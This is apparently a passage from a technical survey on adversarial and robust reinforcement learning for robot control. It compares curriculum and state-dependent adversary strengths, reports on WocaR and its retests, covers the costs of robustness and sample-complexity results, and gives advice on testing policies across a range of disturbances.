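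### The path or the weaker adversary

Unlike the fixed-budget method, the self-paced method raises the budget gradually and settles below the full budget. The linear schedule helps separate the effects of these two differences because it also rises gradually but ends at the full budget.

On Hopper with observation noise, the linear schedule raised the return by 118 over the fixed budget, while the self-paced method raised it by 792. Increasing the budget linearly therefore achieved about 15 per cent of the self-paced method's gain. The share was about 25 per cent on Walker2d and 48 per cent on Humanoid, but on HalfCheetah the linear schedule did worse than the fixed budget. Under the mildest action noise on Hopper, the share was about 60 per cent.

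The linear schedule also did worse than plain PPO on three of the four robots in the table, although it reached the full budget only at the end. This suggests that the full budget was too large for these robots and stopping short of it helped. But the rest of the gain can't all come from the weaker final adversary, because the two schedules also rise at different speeds.

Some evidence suggests that the path matters more than the stopping point. Satheesh and colleagues report that their method stayed robust when they changed α by a factor of ten. By the formula above, this change moves the stopping point far unless β is so small that the schedule nearly reaches its target. In either case, the exact stopping point seems to matter less than the linear schedule's results suggest.

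A direct test would be to train one agent from the start at the budget where the self-paced schedule stopped, and another along the self-paced path with a final stage at the full budget. Satheesh and colleagues tried several fixed budgets in a separate experiment on Hopper, where small budgets gave too little protection and large ones made the policy too cautious. However, the full budget is the only fixed budget in their main comparison.

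There is also some doubt about what ε did in these experiments. The standard versions of these robots are deterministic given the state and action, so a KL adversary has nothing to change. With only one possible next state s′, the dual formula reduces to V(s′) − βε, which is largest at β = 0, where the budget has no effect. If the training used only the recorded next state, ε had an effect only because the learned β had not reached zero, so βε was subtracted from the value estimate. A large fixed budget would then magnify errors in β, and a smaller one would reduce their effect. The experiments would still show that the schedule helps learning, but they would be weaker evidence of how an agent copes with a larger set of environments.

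### Why schedules on size gave different results

The force curriculum failed in the study by Reddi and colleagues, while the self-paced budget worked well for Satheesh and colleagues. The two studies agree more closely on simpler schedules. Increasing the force or budget linearly did badly in both, apart from a modest gain in robustness in the first. The schedule that worked in the second study raises the budget more slowly when robustness greatly reduces performance, and stops before reaching the target.

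The two studies also scheduled different quantities. The force curriculum raises the limit on an adversary that is itself learning. As the limit grows, the adversary has to relearn its attacks, and the agent has to keep up with it. The adversary usually gains by pushing as hard as it can, so a higher limit leads directly to stronger disturbances. DR-SPCRL has no second policy. Its budget, ε, enters the agent's value estimates through a formula, so a small increase in ε only slightly changes what the agent learns from.

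The methods also differ in their safeguards. The force curriculum raises the limit as long as the return stays above ξ, which on the hopping task marks a catastrophically bad policy. An agent can therefore exceed the threshold long before it has mastered the current force. QARL used the same threshold successfully, so a low threshold can't explain the failure by itself, but it may matter more when each increase makes every push larger. In the games Wu and Vorobeychik studied, rejecting bad runs was enough to turn a poor schedule on size into a good one. None of these experiments combined that selection step with the force curriculum.

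The tests could also explain some of the difference. Reddi and colleagues used strong forces chosen to be highly destabilizing, and they measured robustness by changing the robot without adding noise. Satheesh and colleagues also tested random noise. Their baseline was a fixed budget that often ruined the policy, which left more room for a schedule to help.

For an engineer, it is more useful to know whether the agent fails because it meets the full adversary too early or because the full adversary is too strong. In the detour example, a schedule can bring a beginner safely to ε = 0.2, where a skilled agent should take the detour. At ε = 0.4, even a perfect agent should stay put, so an agent trained on a schedule that reaches 0.4 will eventually learn to stay put, however slowly ε rises. Keeping it on the detour requires a lower final budget.

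## Setting the strength state by state

A curriculum changes the adversary's strength over time, but at any moment it applies the same limit in every state, even though a disturbance that is harmless in one state can be fatal in another. Suppose a gust can push a robot up to 30 centimeters sideways before the robot reacts. In an open field, the robot drifts off its line and walks on. On a bridge with 10 centimeters to spare on either side, it falls. If the limit is 30 centimeters everywhere, no policy can cross the bridge. If it is 10 centimeters everywhere, the agent can learn to cross but never practices recovering from the larger gusts it will meet in the field.

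Schott and colleagues therefore set the limit separately for each state. They want the agent to learn to recover from disturbances without abandoning its task, which requires strong disturbances where recovery is possible. They also want the agent to choose a safer route when the risky one isn't worth it, so the adversary must keep some of its strength near the danger.

### A guaranteed share of the reward

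Their *reward-preserving attack* has to leave a fixed share of the reward within reach. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the best policy can expect after taking action a in state s. Without an adversary this value is Q_nom, and against the strongest adversary in the uncertainty set it is Q_worst. An attack ξ is allowed at s and a if

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

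where Q_ξ is the value for the best policy adapted to that attack. The *preservation level* α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the adversary may do anything in the uncertainty set, and at 1 it may not lower the achievable return at all. This α is unrelated to the regret weight, which mixes harm and solvability in a single score. Here solvability is a condition that the adversary has to meet at every state and action.

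The condition depends on how much reward a well-adapted policy could get, so an attack is allowed to hurt the current agent badly as long as a better policy could cope with it.

In the gust example, any α above 0 limits the adversary to a 10-centimeter push on the bridge, because a larger push makes a fall certain. In the field, the adversary can use all 30 centimeters if the push does no harm. But if each centimeter delayed the robot slightly, α = 0.6 would cap the push at 12 centimeters, however short the total delay. The rule limits the share of the possible loss, whatever its size, so it can restrain the adversary even where the possible loss is small.

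Halving the budget everywhere would not preserve half of the gap, although it would be simpler. The detour in the bridge example returns 8 without an adversary and 2.62 at ε = 0.2. Halving ε to 0.1 gives 4.72, which preserves only 39 per cent of the gap because the risk compounds over five exposed steps. To preserve half of the gap at every step, ε has to start at 0.058 and can reach 0.1 only at the last exposed step. It has to be smaller at the early steps because later disturbances account for part of the permitted loss.

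### When the agent changes its route

If the adversary uses its full allowance, each action is worth α times its nominal value plus 1 − α times its worst-case value. An agent that prefers action a in the nominal environment then switches to a′ when

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(a')-Q_{\text{worst}}(a)\ >\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\bigl[Q_{\text{nom}}(a)-Q_{\text{nom}}(a')\bigr]$$

The worst-case gain from switching must exceed the nominal loss multiplied by α/(1 − α), which is 1 at α = 0.5, 1.5 at 0.6 and 9 at 0.9. Schott and colleagues add a correction for attacks that can't use their full allowance, but it is zero in the bridge example.

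At ε = 0.2, taking the detour instead of the bridge loses 2 in the nominal environment and gains 2.38 in the worst case.

| Preservation level α | Bridge | Detour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 2.62 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 5.12 | 5.31 | Detour |
| 0.6 | 6.10 | 5.85 | Bridge |
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | Bridge |

The agent takes the detour at α = 0.5, where the gain of 2.38 exceeds the required 2, but not at α = 0.6, where the required gain is 3. The choice changes at α ≈ 0.54.

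The rule also protects against a budget that is too large. At ε = 0.4, the ordinary robust objective makes the agent stay put. With reward-preserving attacks, the agent takes the detour for any α between about 0.05 and 0.76, so the engineer doesn't have to set α precisely to avoid this.

Schott and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty set is so large that all actions tie in the worst case, the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would without an adversary. It can still learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to avoid danger. The engineer therefore still has to choose the uncertainty set carefully, although the likely error is now too little caution rather than too much.

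In the grid world where robust value iteration kept the agent away from the goal, a reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached it. In the earlier rough calculation, trying to reach the goal is worth 1 without an adversary and 2q − 1 in the worst case, where q is the chance of success. At α = 0.3, trying is better than staying away once q exceeds 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the agent plans for the worst case. Above α = 0.5, trying is better even if the worst case is certain failure.

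The grid-world algorithm first computes the nominal and worst-case values and uses them to set a threshold for each state and action. It then updates the values quickly and the adversary's radius slowly, shrinking the radius wherever the value is below its threshold. Changing the radius for one state and action changes the values elsewhere, so Schott and colleagues can guarantee only a locally stable solution, and a better one may exist.

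### Learning how strong the attack may be

A robot has too many states for these exact calculations. The deep learning version splits each attack into a direction and a magnitude η. Any existing attack can supply the direction, such as the change in the sensor readings that most reduces the agent's estimated return. Value networks, or *critics*, then set the magnitude at each step:

1. Estimate the return from the current state with no disturbance and with constant disturbances of the maximum size. Weight these by α and 1 − α to get the threshold.
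2. Estimate the return for 40 candidate magnitudes, starting at the maximum and shrinking by a quarter each time. The critic for this step takes the magnitude as an input and assumes that reward-preserving attacks will follow.
3. Find the largest candidate that meets the threshold, η*.
4. Draw the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution, with a 99 per cent chance of falling below η*.

The random draw trains the critics on the full range of magnitudes. It also makes the adversary much weaker, since the average draw is about 22 per cent of η*. Schott and colleagues note that a lower α can offset this weakening.

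The definition also requires knowing the best policy against each attack, which is unknown during training. The method substitutes a *reference policy*, a copy of the agent that lags behind it. After each round of training, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way toward the agent's. The threshold therefore depends on what a recent version of the agent can do. If the agent has never learned to survive a strong push, the adversary won't apply one, even if a better policy could survive it. PAIRED has a similar weakness when its second agent can't solve a task.

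The critics have to keep learning too, because the agent reaches new states as its policy changes. If their estimates go out of date, the chosen magnitude can drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and the agent may lose robustness it had gained.

### Constant, random and adaptive magnitudes

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with attacks on the observations. They trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks and then another 30 million with them, using three random seeds per setting. In a preliminary test with the agent frozen, lowering α increased the disturbances and reduced returns, as intended. When the agent also trained, α values from 0.3 to 0.7 gave strong returns across the range of test magnitudes, and 0.6 worked best.

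Agents trained at one constant magnitude did well against attacks of that size but lost much of the benefit when attacks were considerably weaker or stronger. Training with magnitudes drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum gave protection over a wider range, but the adaptive agent with α = 0.6 earned more reward than the uniformly trained agents at every test magnitude and without an attack. Two other ways of choosing the attack direction, one of them random, gave similar results, although agents trained at one magnitude sometimes did slightly better at that magnitude.

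These results support adaptive training as a whole, but they don't show that adjusting the strength to the state caused the improvement. The adaptive method also draws many small disturbances and a few large ones. If η* were 0.3 in every state, the average draw would be about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for uniform draws up to 0.3. Training with the same exponential distribution and a fixed η* would separate the two effects. It would also help to compare the method with one whose strength changes over time but not between states.

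HalfCheetah is not an ideal test of the idea either. It runs on flat ground and a fall does not end the episode, so the task has nothing like a narrow bridge. The attacks were also fairly mild, with a total size of at most 0.2 in straight-line distance, compared with up to 0.62 in other experiments on this robot. None came from an adversary that had learned to plan ahead.

The largest gap in the evidence is in disturbed dynamics. Schott and colleagues describe an algorithm for this case but leave the experiments to future work, so the only test is the grid world, where the transition probabilities are known. We don't yet know how well a learned critic can find the right strength near a real bridge.

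### Weighting the states instead of the attack

A different approach keeps the adversary's budget the same in every state and trains the agent to resist it most where mistakes do the most harm. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR, the worst-case method used as a baseline in several of the earlier experiments. It defends against altered observations without training an adversary.

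It relies on the fact that false readings do harm only by changing the agent's action. For each state, the method calculates bounds on the actions that the policy could choose if every reading were off by up to ε. A critic then learns the worst-case value from the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')$$

where 𝒜_adv(s′) is the set of actions that the adversary could induce in the next state, and Q̲ is the worst-case value of an action. The critic can learn from transitions that the agent has already recorded, so it needs no extra runs in the simulator. The bounds usually include some actions that no allowed disturbance could produce. In principle, this makes the estimate err on the side of pessimism.

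Training adds this worst-case value to the agent's usual objective with a weight κ. The agent then prefers a safer action when κ times the gain in worst-case value exceeds the loss in nominal value. This is the switching rule of Schott and colleagues with κ = (1 − α)/α. Liang and colleagues raised κ gradually to 0.8 on three of their robots, which would correspond to an α of about 0.56, though the match is only approximate because training rescales the rewards. In their experiments, higher values of κ improved the return under attack but lowered it when there was no attack.

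The state weights come from a separate part of the method, which penalizes the policy for changing its action when the readings change slightly. The penalty at each state is multiplied by

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the best and worst actions there. At the edge of a bridge, where one step leads to a return of 10 and another to −10, the weight is 20. In a field where the worst step costs 0.1, the weight is 0.1, so the penalty is 200 times as strong at the bridge. In the video game Pong, the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle. Unlike a reward-preserving attack, though, the weight does nothing to make an impossible crossing possible. It only makes the agent's actions steadier where an error would be expensive.

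Liang and colleagues found that removing the weights reduced robustness on all four robots they tested, and that adding them to an older method improved it. WocaR also trained faster, taking 2 million steps on Hopper, compared with 5 million for the strongest earlier method, which alternates between training the agent and a learned attacker. Protection was still limited in harder cases, such as the video game RoadRunner, where WocaR scored about 44,000 without an attack and 8,239 under the strongest one.

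### How the results held up

Later studies found much less protection on most robots. The table gives the lowest return under attack in the original experiments, then in two retests. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports the 2025 results. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports the 2026 results and did not include Ant in this comparison.

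| Robot | Strongest earlier method, 2022 | WocaR, 2022 | WocaR, 2025 retest | WocaR, 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,840 | 4,269 | 1,566 | −89 |
| Hopper | 1,529 | 2,390 | 1,575 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,248 | 2,722 | 3,791 | 185 |
| Ant | 2,986 | 3,164 | −637 | – |

Part of the decline probably comes from stronger attacks, since Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 learned attackers against each agent. But they also wrote their own version of WocaR and used a different network, and the higher Walker2d result in 2025 suggests that training runs vary widely. The WocaR policies in the 2026 retest were fragile but not over-conservative, because they still earned 5,666 on HalfCheetah and 6,403 on Walker2d without an attack.

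Andam and colleagues also report that the WocaR code leaves out the state weights described in the WocaR paper. This weakens the case for the weights, because anyone who ran that code would have tested the method without them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes an attempt to combine WocaR with SAC that did not work consistently across the four robots.

Andam and colleagues propose a successor, Advis, that drops both the state weights and the extra critic. It uses the same kind of bounds to estimate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack, and reweights the recorded returns accordingly. If an attack makes every action 10 per cent less likely, a 50-step run keeps only 0.5 per cent of its weight, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. To limit this, Advis works with short stretches of each run and raises ε gradually.

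Its lowest returns under attack were the best of the six methods tested, at 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. However, its returns without an attack were 16, 22 and 28 per cent lower than WocaR's on the same robots, respectively. On HalfCheetah, the older RADIAL method did nearly as well under attack, at 4,028, without estimating long-term worst-case returns.

Another option is to apply the caution when the agent acts instead of when it learns. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied an agent that tracks every state it could be in, given what it has observed, and picks the action with the best worst-case value over those states. The degree of caution therefore varies with the situation. When all the possible states favor the same action, the agent takes that action.

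The original method used worst-case values both to choose actions and to learn. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two uses separately in two grid worlds and CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. Most of the robustness came from the rule for choosing actions, while worst-case learning added a smaller gain in one of the grid worlds. The rule takes extra computation at every decision and can be overly cautious when there is no attacker. But an engineer could relax it without retraining the agent, which isn't possible when the caution is built into the policy.

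## What robustness costs and how to test the chosen strength

Many robust policies earn less reward than ordinary ones when nothing disturbs them, but some earn as much or more. Part of the loss can be unavoidable for a given adversary budget, and a smaller budget reduces that part. The rest comes from training that fails to find the best policy, and only better training reduces it.

### When the best policy changes

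No policy can have a higher return in the nominal environment than that environment's optimal policy, so robustness lowers nominal return whenever a different policy has the best worst case. In the three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes, the agent switches to a coin toss once the adversary can push p below one half, and loses almost 30 per cent of the nominal return. This loss was calculated exactly, so better training could not remove it. The argument also applies when the adversary disturbs the agent's actions, because the disturbance changes what happens after the agent has chosen.

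False observations can change the best policy too. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. An agent that sees clearly should take the short bridge, but in thick fog the wider one may be better.

However, Pinto and colleagues report in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training raised the average return on four of their five robots, even when the test had no adversary. The returns also varied less between training runs. On the fifth robot, the inverted pendulum, adversarial training and training without an adversary did about equally well.

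These results don't contradict the argument, because the ordinary policies weren't optimal. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of training runs on tasks such as Walker2d produce a stable walk. An adversary that makes training more reliable can raise the average return over many runs without changing the best achievable return. The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. In Reddi and colleagues' SAC experiments, the standard adversarial loop slightly lowered performance without disturbances.

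### When the optimal policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that the optimal policy and the policy robust to attacks on observations can be the same. In their setting, the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, and the adversary can replace the true state with any state within a distance ε. Their key assumption is that every state the adversary could show has the same best action as the true state.

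An agent that follows the nominal optimal policy picks the right action whatever it sees, so the attack doesn't lower its return. No other policy can do better under attack, because a misled agent is still choosing actions in the nominal environment, where the optimal policy already gets the highest return.

The assumption can fail near states where two actions are equally good, or where the optimal values jump. Li and colleagues estimate that the volume of these states shrinks like εᵈ, where d is the number of state dimensions. With 17 dimensions, this volume would be negligible.

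This estimate seems too optimistic for many tasks. It applies when ties occur at isolated points, but where the best action changes from one region to the next, the ties usually form a boundary between the regions. The exceptional states then fill a strip of width 2ε around the boundary. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a single flat boundary makes 10 per cent of the states exceptional, however many dimensions there are.

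An agent may also spend much of its time near such a boundary. Balancing a pole means correcting left and right around the upright position, and crossing a narrow bridge means steering back toward the middle. In fog, the agent can mistake one side of the bridge for the other, where the best action is different. The assumption therefore fails on the bridge, and the theorem doesn't apply there. It also doesn't cover adversaries that change the dynamics or the agent's commands.

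*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may show the agent only states that have the same best action as the true state. The result then follows almost by definition, so its practical relevance depends on how closely real attacks fit the restriction. The theory still assumes a finite set of actions, although the experiments include robots that apply continuous forces. For these robots, the best force usually changes slightly between states, so a false state will rarely have exactly the same best force as the true one, though the error may reduce the reward very little.

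### Why ordinary training misses the robust policy

Ordinary training produces fragile agents even if the optimal policy it aims for is robust. The 2024 analysis attributes this to how training measures errors. Ordinary value learning reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if the estimates are badly wrong in a few narrow places.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the adversary can shift it by 0.01. If the agent chooses wrongly in fifty evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00002 wide, it errs in only 0.1 per cent of states. But every state is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so the adversary can mislead the agent in any state.

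The remedy is to reduce the largest error instead of the average error. The method CAR-DQN approximates this by giving more weight to recorded transitions where a false observation causes a larger error. Li and colleagues tested three error measures on Atari games, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Each cell gives the undisturbed score, then the lower of the scores under two attacks.

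| Game | Average error | Squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 0 | 1,315 / 19 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,050 |

Reducing the largest error gave almost complete protection, and only Freeway lost any undisturbed score. This is good evidence that a policy can become robust to very small attacks with little loss of undisturbed score. But these attacks were limited to one brightness level, much less than the 25 levels that Wu and Vorobeychik used in some tests, and the shared-action assumption becomes harder to satisfy as attacks grow.

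### A conflict that comes from training

Robots trained against stronger attacks still lose much of their nominal return. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary PPO with PPO trained against the strongest observation adversary they could find. They trained 17 agents per method and tested the median agent with six kinds of attack.

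Their own method, BARPO, keeps the same limit on the size of the disturbance, but its adversary shows the agent the reading that most changes the agent's action probabilities, instead of the one that most reduces its return. BARPO also adds ordinary, undisturbed training to the agent's training objective. Each cell in the table gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under attack.

| Robot (ε) | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
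|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the undisturbed return by between 32 and 72 per cent. BARPO recovered most of this loss and gave better protection on every robot, so robustness did not require most of the loss. Because a better robust policy existed for the same limit on the adversary, the policies trained against the strongest adversary were not over-conservative in the strict sense.

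Li and colleagues attribute the loss to gradient-based training, which stops when no small change to the policy improves its score. A very strong adversary sharply lowers the scores of fragile policies. The agent can get stuck at a robust but poor policy because every route to a better one passes through policies that do worse under attack. In one small example, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

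Adding ordinary training to the strongest-adversary method also recovers the undisturbed return, which reaches 4,997 on HalfCheetah and 5,390 on Ant. But the lowest returns under attack are only 1,086 and 1,185, so much of BARPO's protection on these robots comes from its change to the adversary.

Even with BARPO, the attacks reduce HalfCheetah's return by about a third. If the optimal policy were fully robust and training had found it, the attacks would do no harm. Either training still doesn't find the optimal policy, or an ε of 0.15 is large enough to change the best action. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

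### How much data a robust policy needs

Learning a robust policy can also take more data, though sometimes it takes less. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that can sample the nominal environment from any state and action. The uncertainty set is rectangular, with the same budget everywhere, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, finding an ordinary policy within x of the best return takes about

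$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3x^2}$$

samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the adversary can move up to ε of the probability at each step (a limit known as total variation distance), finding a robust policy takes about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\,\varepsilon)\,x^2}.$$

This is never more than the number of samples that ordinary reinforcement learning needs, and with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, it is 20 times smaller. Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every such problem.

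A larger budget makes the problem easier because it shortens the agent's horizon, as with the R-contamination set. The values of any two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is 4.8 in this example instead of 100, and smaller differences take fewer samples to estimate. Needing fewer samples is no reason to choose a large budget, because the shorter horizon also makes the agent neglect distant rewards.

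The result is very different for χ² divergence, which measures each change in probability relative to its nominal value. Shi and colleagues prove that with a budget of about 1, learning a robust policy takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as learning an ordinary one, or 100 times as many when γ is 0.99. A χ² adversary with a budget of 1 can raise the probability of a fall from 0.1 per cent to 3.3 per cent. If the nominal probability is 0.2 per cent, the adversary can raise it to 4.7 per cent. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the nominal probability therefore changes the worst case by 1.4 points, so the agent needs many samples to estimate the frequency of rare events accurately enough.

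With a KL budget, the number of samples needed for robust learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. Under the bounds proved by Wang and colleagues, with γ = 0.99 and a rarest transition of probability 0.01, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning when the budget is below about 0.0001. At a budget of 0.5, it needs on the order of a hundred times as many. Above 4.6, robust learning becomes the worst-path problem, and roughly 100 samples of each state-action pair are enough.

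### When ordinary training is robust enough

Sometimes an engineer can skip robust training. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) study an agent that maximizes its average reward per step against an adversary that can move up to ε of the probability. The *bias span* H₀ measures how much the starting state affects the total reward when the agent acts optimally without an adversary. They prove that for at least one policy that is optimal without the adversary, the average reward falls by at most εH₀ in the worst case.

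If H₀ is 10 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. An engineer who can accept a loss of 0.02 can therefore use ordinary training. If the engineer needs a smaller loss than the bound guarantees, the number of samples grows in proportion to

$$\min(H_0,H_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon H_\varepsilon^2,$$

where H_ε is the corresponding span with the adversary present. If both spans are 50 and ε is 0.1, this gives 300 instead of 50, so robustness multiplies the amount of data by six.

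This is compatible with the finding that total variation never makes learning harder, because Shi and colleagues give the adversary the same budget at every state and action, while Yang and colleagues allow it to be smaller in some places. With the same budget everywhere, the adversary can always send the agent to the worst state with probability ε, so H_ε can't exceed 1/ε. The extra term is then no larger than H_ε. If the budget is smaller in some states, the span can be much larger. Setting the strength state by state can therefore require more data, even though it gives the adversary less freedom.

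### Learning without a simulator

All these results assume the agent can sample any state directly. An agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment may never visit the states an adversary would send it to. For example, a robot that never falls in training has no experience of getting up, but a total variation adversary can still make it fall.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that this can make efficient learning impossible in some games with several agents, where no algorithm can bring its average loss per episode down to zero, however long it trains. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) shows that a single agent can learn efficiently if, in the nominal environment, it reaches the states that matter in the worst case often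 enough.

For a χ² budget of ε, *ORVIT* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the data needed for this kind of learning, and both grow in proportion to 1 + ε. Raising the budget from 1 to 3 therefore doubles the data needed.

These theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't predict how much training a neural network needs. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, alternating training with PPO took 10 million steps on three robots and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO.

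### Testing across a range of disturbances

An engineer can't determine from theory which adversary strength suits a particular robot, so the engineer has to test several. A useful test measures each policy's return without disturbances and at several disturbance sizes, including some larger than those in training.

*Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains legged robots with pushes of up to 150 newtons, then tests them in simulation with pushes of 50 to 300 newtons, each lasting a tenth of a second. The robot had to walk for five seconds without falling. The push came at a random moment so that the result wouldn't depend on the robot's posture. The results are broken down by the direction and size of the push, which can reveal weaknesses that a single success rate could hide, such as always falling when pushed from the left.

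The engineer can then weight the results by how often each disturbance is likely to occur. In the bridge example, suppose ε is 0.05 on calm days and 0.4 on rough ones. The bridge earns 7.15 on a calm day and −5.68 on a rough one, while the detour earns 6.19 and 0.62. The bridge has the higher average return only if rough days make up less than about 13 per cent of days. Even then, an engineer who can't accept an occasional large loss may prefer the detour.

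The tests should also include disturbances unlike those in training, as Pinto and colleagues did by varying mass and friction. If a policy can handle only the kind of disturbance it was trained against, its results may be a poor guide to how it will perform when the simulator is inaccurate.

Comparing the adversary with other ways of improving the policy also helps. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) studies a two-legged robot whose legs contain closed loops of linked parts, which simulators often simplify. Under external forces, the policy trained on the simplified model fell after 4.77 seconds on average. Modeling the loops accurately extended this to 8.48 seconds, and adding an adversary extended it to 9.71. The more accurate model added about three times as much time as the adversary did.

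### How a weak attacker misleads

Tests with preset disturbances can miss weaknesses that a deliberate attacker would find, so Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. Reusing the adversary from training isn't enough, because the policy has already adapted to it.

A new adversary can also be too weak, depending on how it learns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tested policies against attackers trained with PPO and SAC and against several attacks that need no training. The next table gives the lowest return of each of four Walker2d policies, without and with the SAC-trained attackers.

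| Defense | Without SAC-trained attackers | With SAC-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 1,961 | 540 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,967 | 281 |
| Alternating training | 3,284 | 2,359 |
| WocaR | 3,791 | 3,791 |

The policy with the smoothness penalty looks like the most robust of the four until the SAC-trained attackers are included, when it does worst, even below the undefended policy. On Hopper, the PPO-trained attackers were stronger instead. They reduced the return of the policy with the smoothness penalty to 1,528, while the SAC-trained ones reduced it only to 3,278. A tester should therefore train attackers with several learning algorithms and judge each policy by its worst result.

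Some attacks raise the return. In the 2026 experiments of Li and colleagues, the Hopper policy trained against the strongest adversary had a return of 2,101 when undisturbed and 3,156 under an attack guided by value estimates. That attack was not the worst case, and the policy behaved poorly enough when undisturbed that false readings improved it.

### How a normalized score misleads

Researchers often report robustness as the percentage of return that a policy loses under attack. This makes robots with different reward scales easier to compare, but it favors policies that earn little even without an attack. In the bridge example, staying put gets a perfect score because it always earns 1. The detour loses 67 per cent of its return at ε = 0.2, but still earns 2.62.

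The same thing happens in real experiments. On Ant, BARPO's policy earns 2,825 under the worst attack, compared with 1,648 for the policy trained against the strongest adversary, and about three times as much when undisturbed. But BARPO's policy loses 44 per cent of its return under attack, while the other loses about 4 per cent, so comparing percentage losses makes the lower-earning policy look far more robust. Reporting the returns with and without the attack avoids this problem.

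### How many training runs to test

Training results vary widely between random seeds, so a few runs can mislead. If one training run in five produces a bad policy, there is about an even chance that a study with three runs will include no bad policies. That chance is 33 per cent with five runs and about 2 per cent with 17. Testing a single policy for more episodes doesn't help, because it gives no information about other training runs.

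The median also reveals little about how often training fails, because it hides bad runs as long as they are in the minority. Pinto and colleagues instead ranked their 50 policies by return and plotted the whole range. Occasional failures may be acceptable if the engineer will train many policies and deploy only the best, but the failed runs still use compute.

If an engineer tries ten adversary strengths and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because it was partly due to luck. Retraining at that strength with new random seeds gives a fairer estimate.

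### Tests on a real robot

Attaching known weights is a simple way to vary the disturbance on hardware. In simulation, *ADAPT* applies a constant downward force of 10 to 40 newtons to one hand of a humanoid. Weights of 1 to 4 kilograms attached to the same hand of the real robot produce about the same forces, so the engineer can check whether the simulated results hold on the real machine.

The ADAPT experiments compare a policy that receives an estimate of the disturbance with one designed and trained the same way but without the estimate. The policy with the estimate did better at force levels within and beyond the training range. This supports giving the robot information about the load, but it doesn't show how strong the disturbances should be during training. To find out, an engineer could train several policies at different disturbance strengths and test each one on the robot with the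 same set of loads, including no load.
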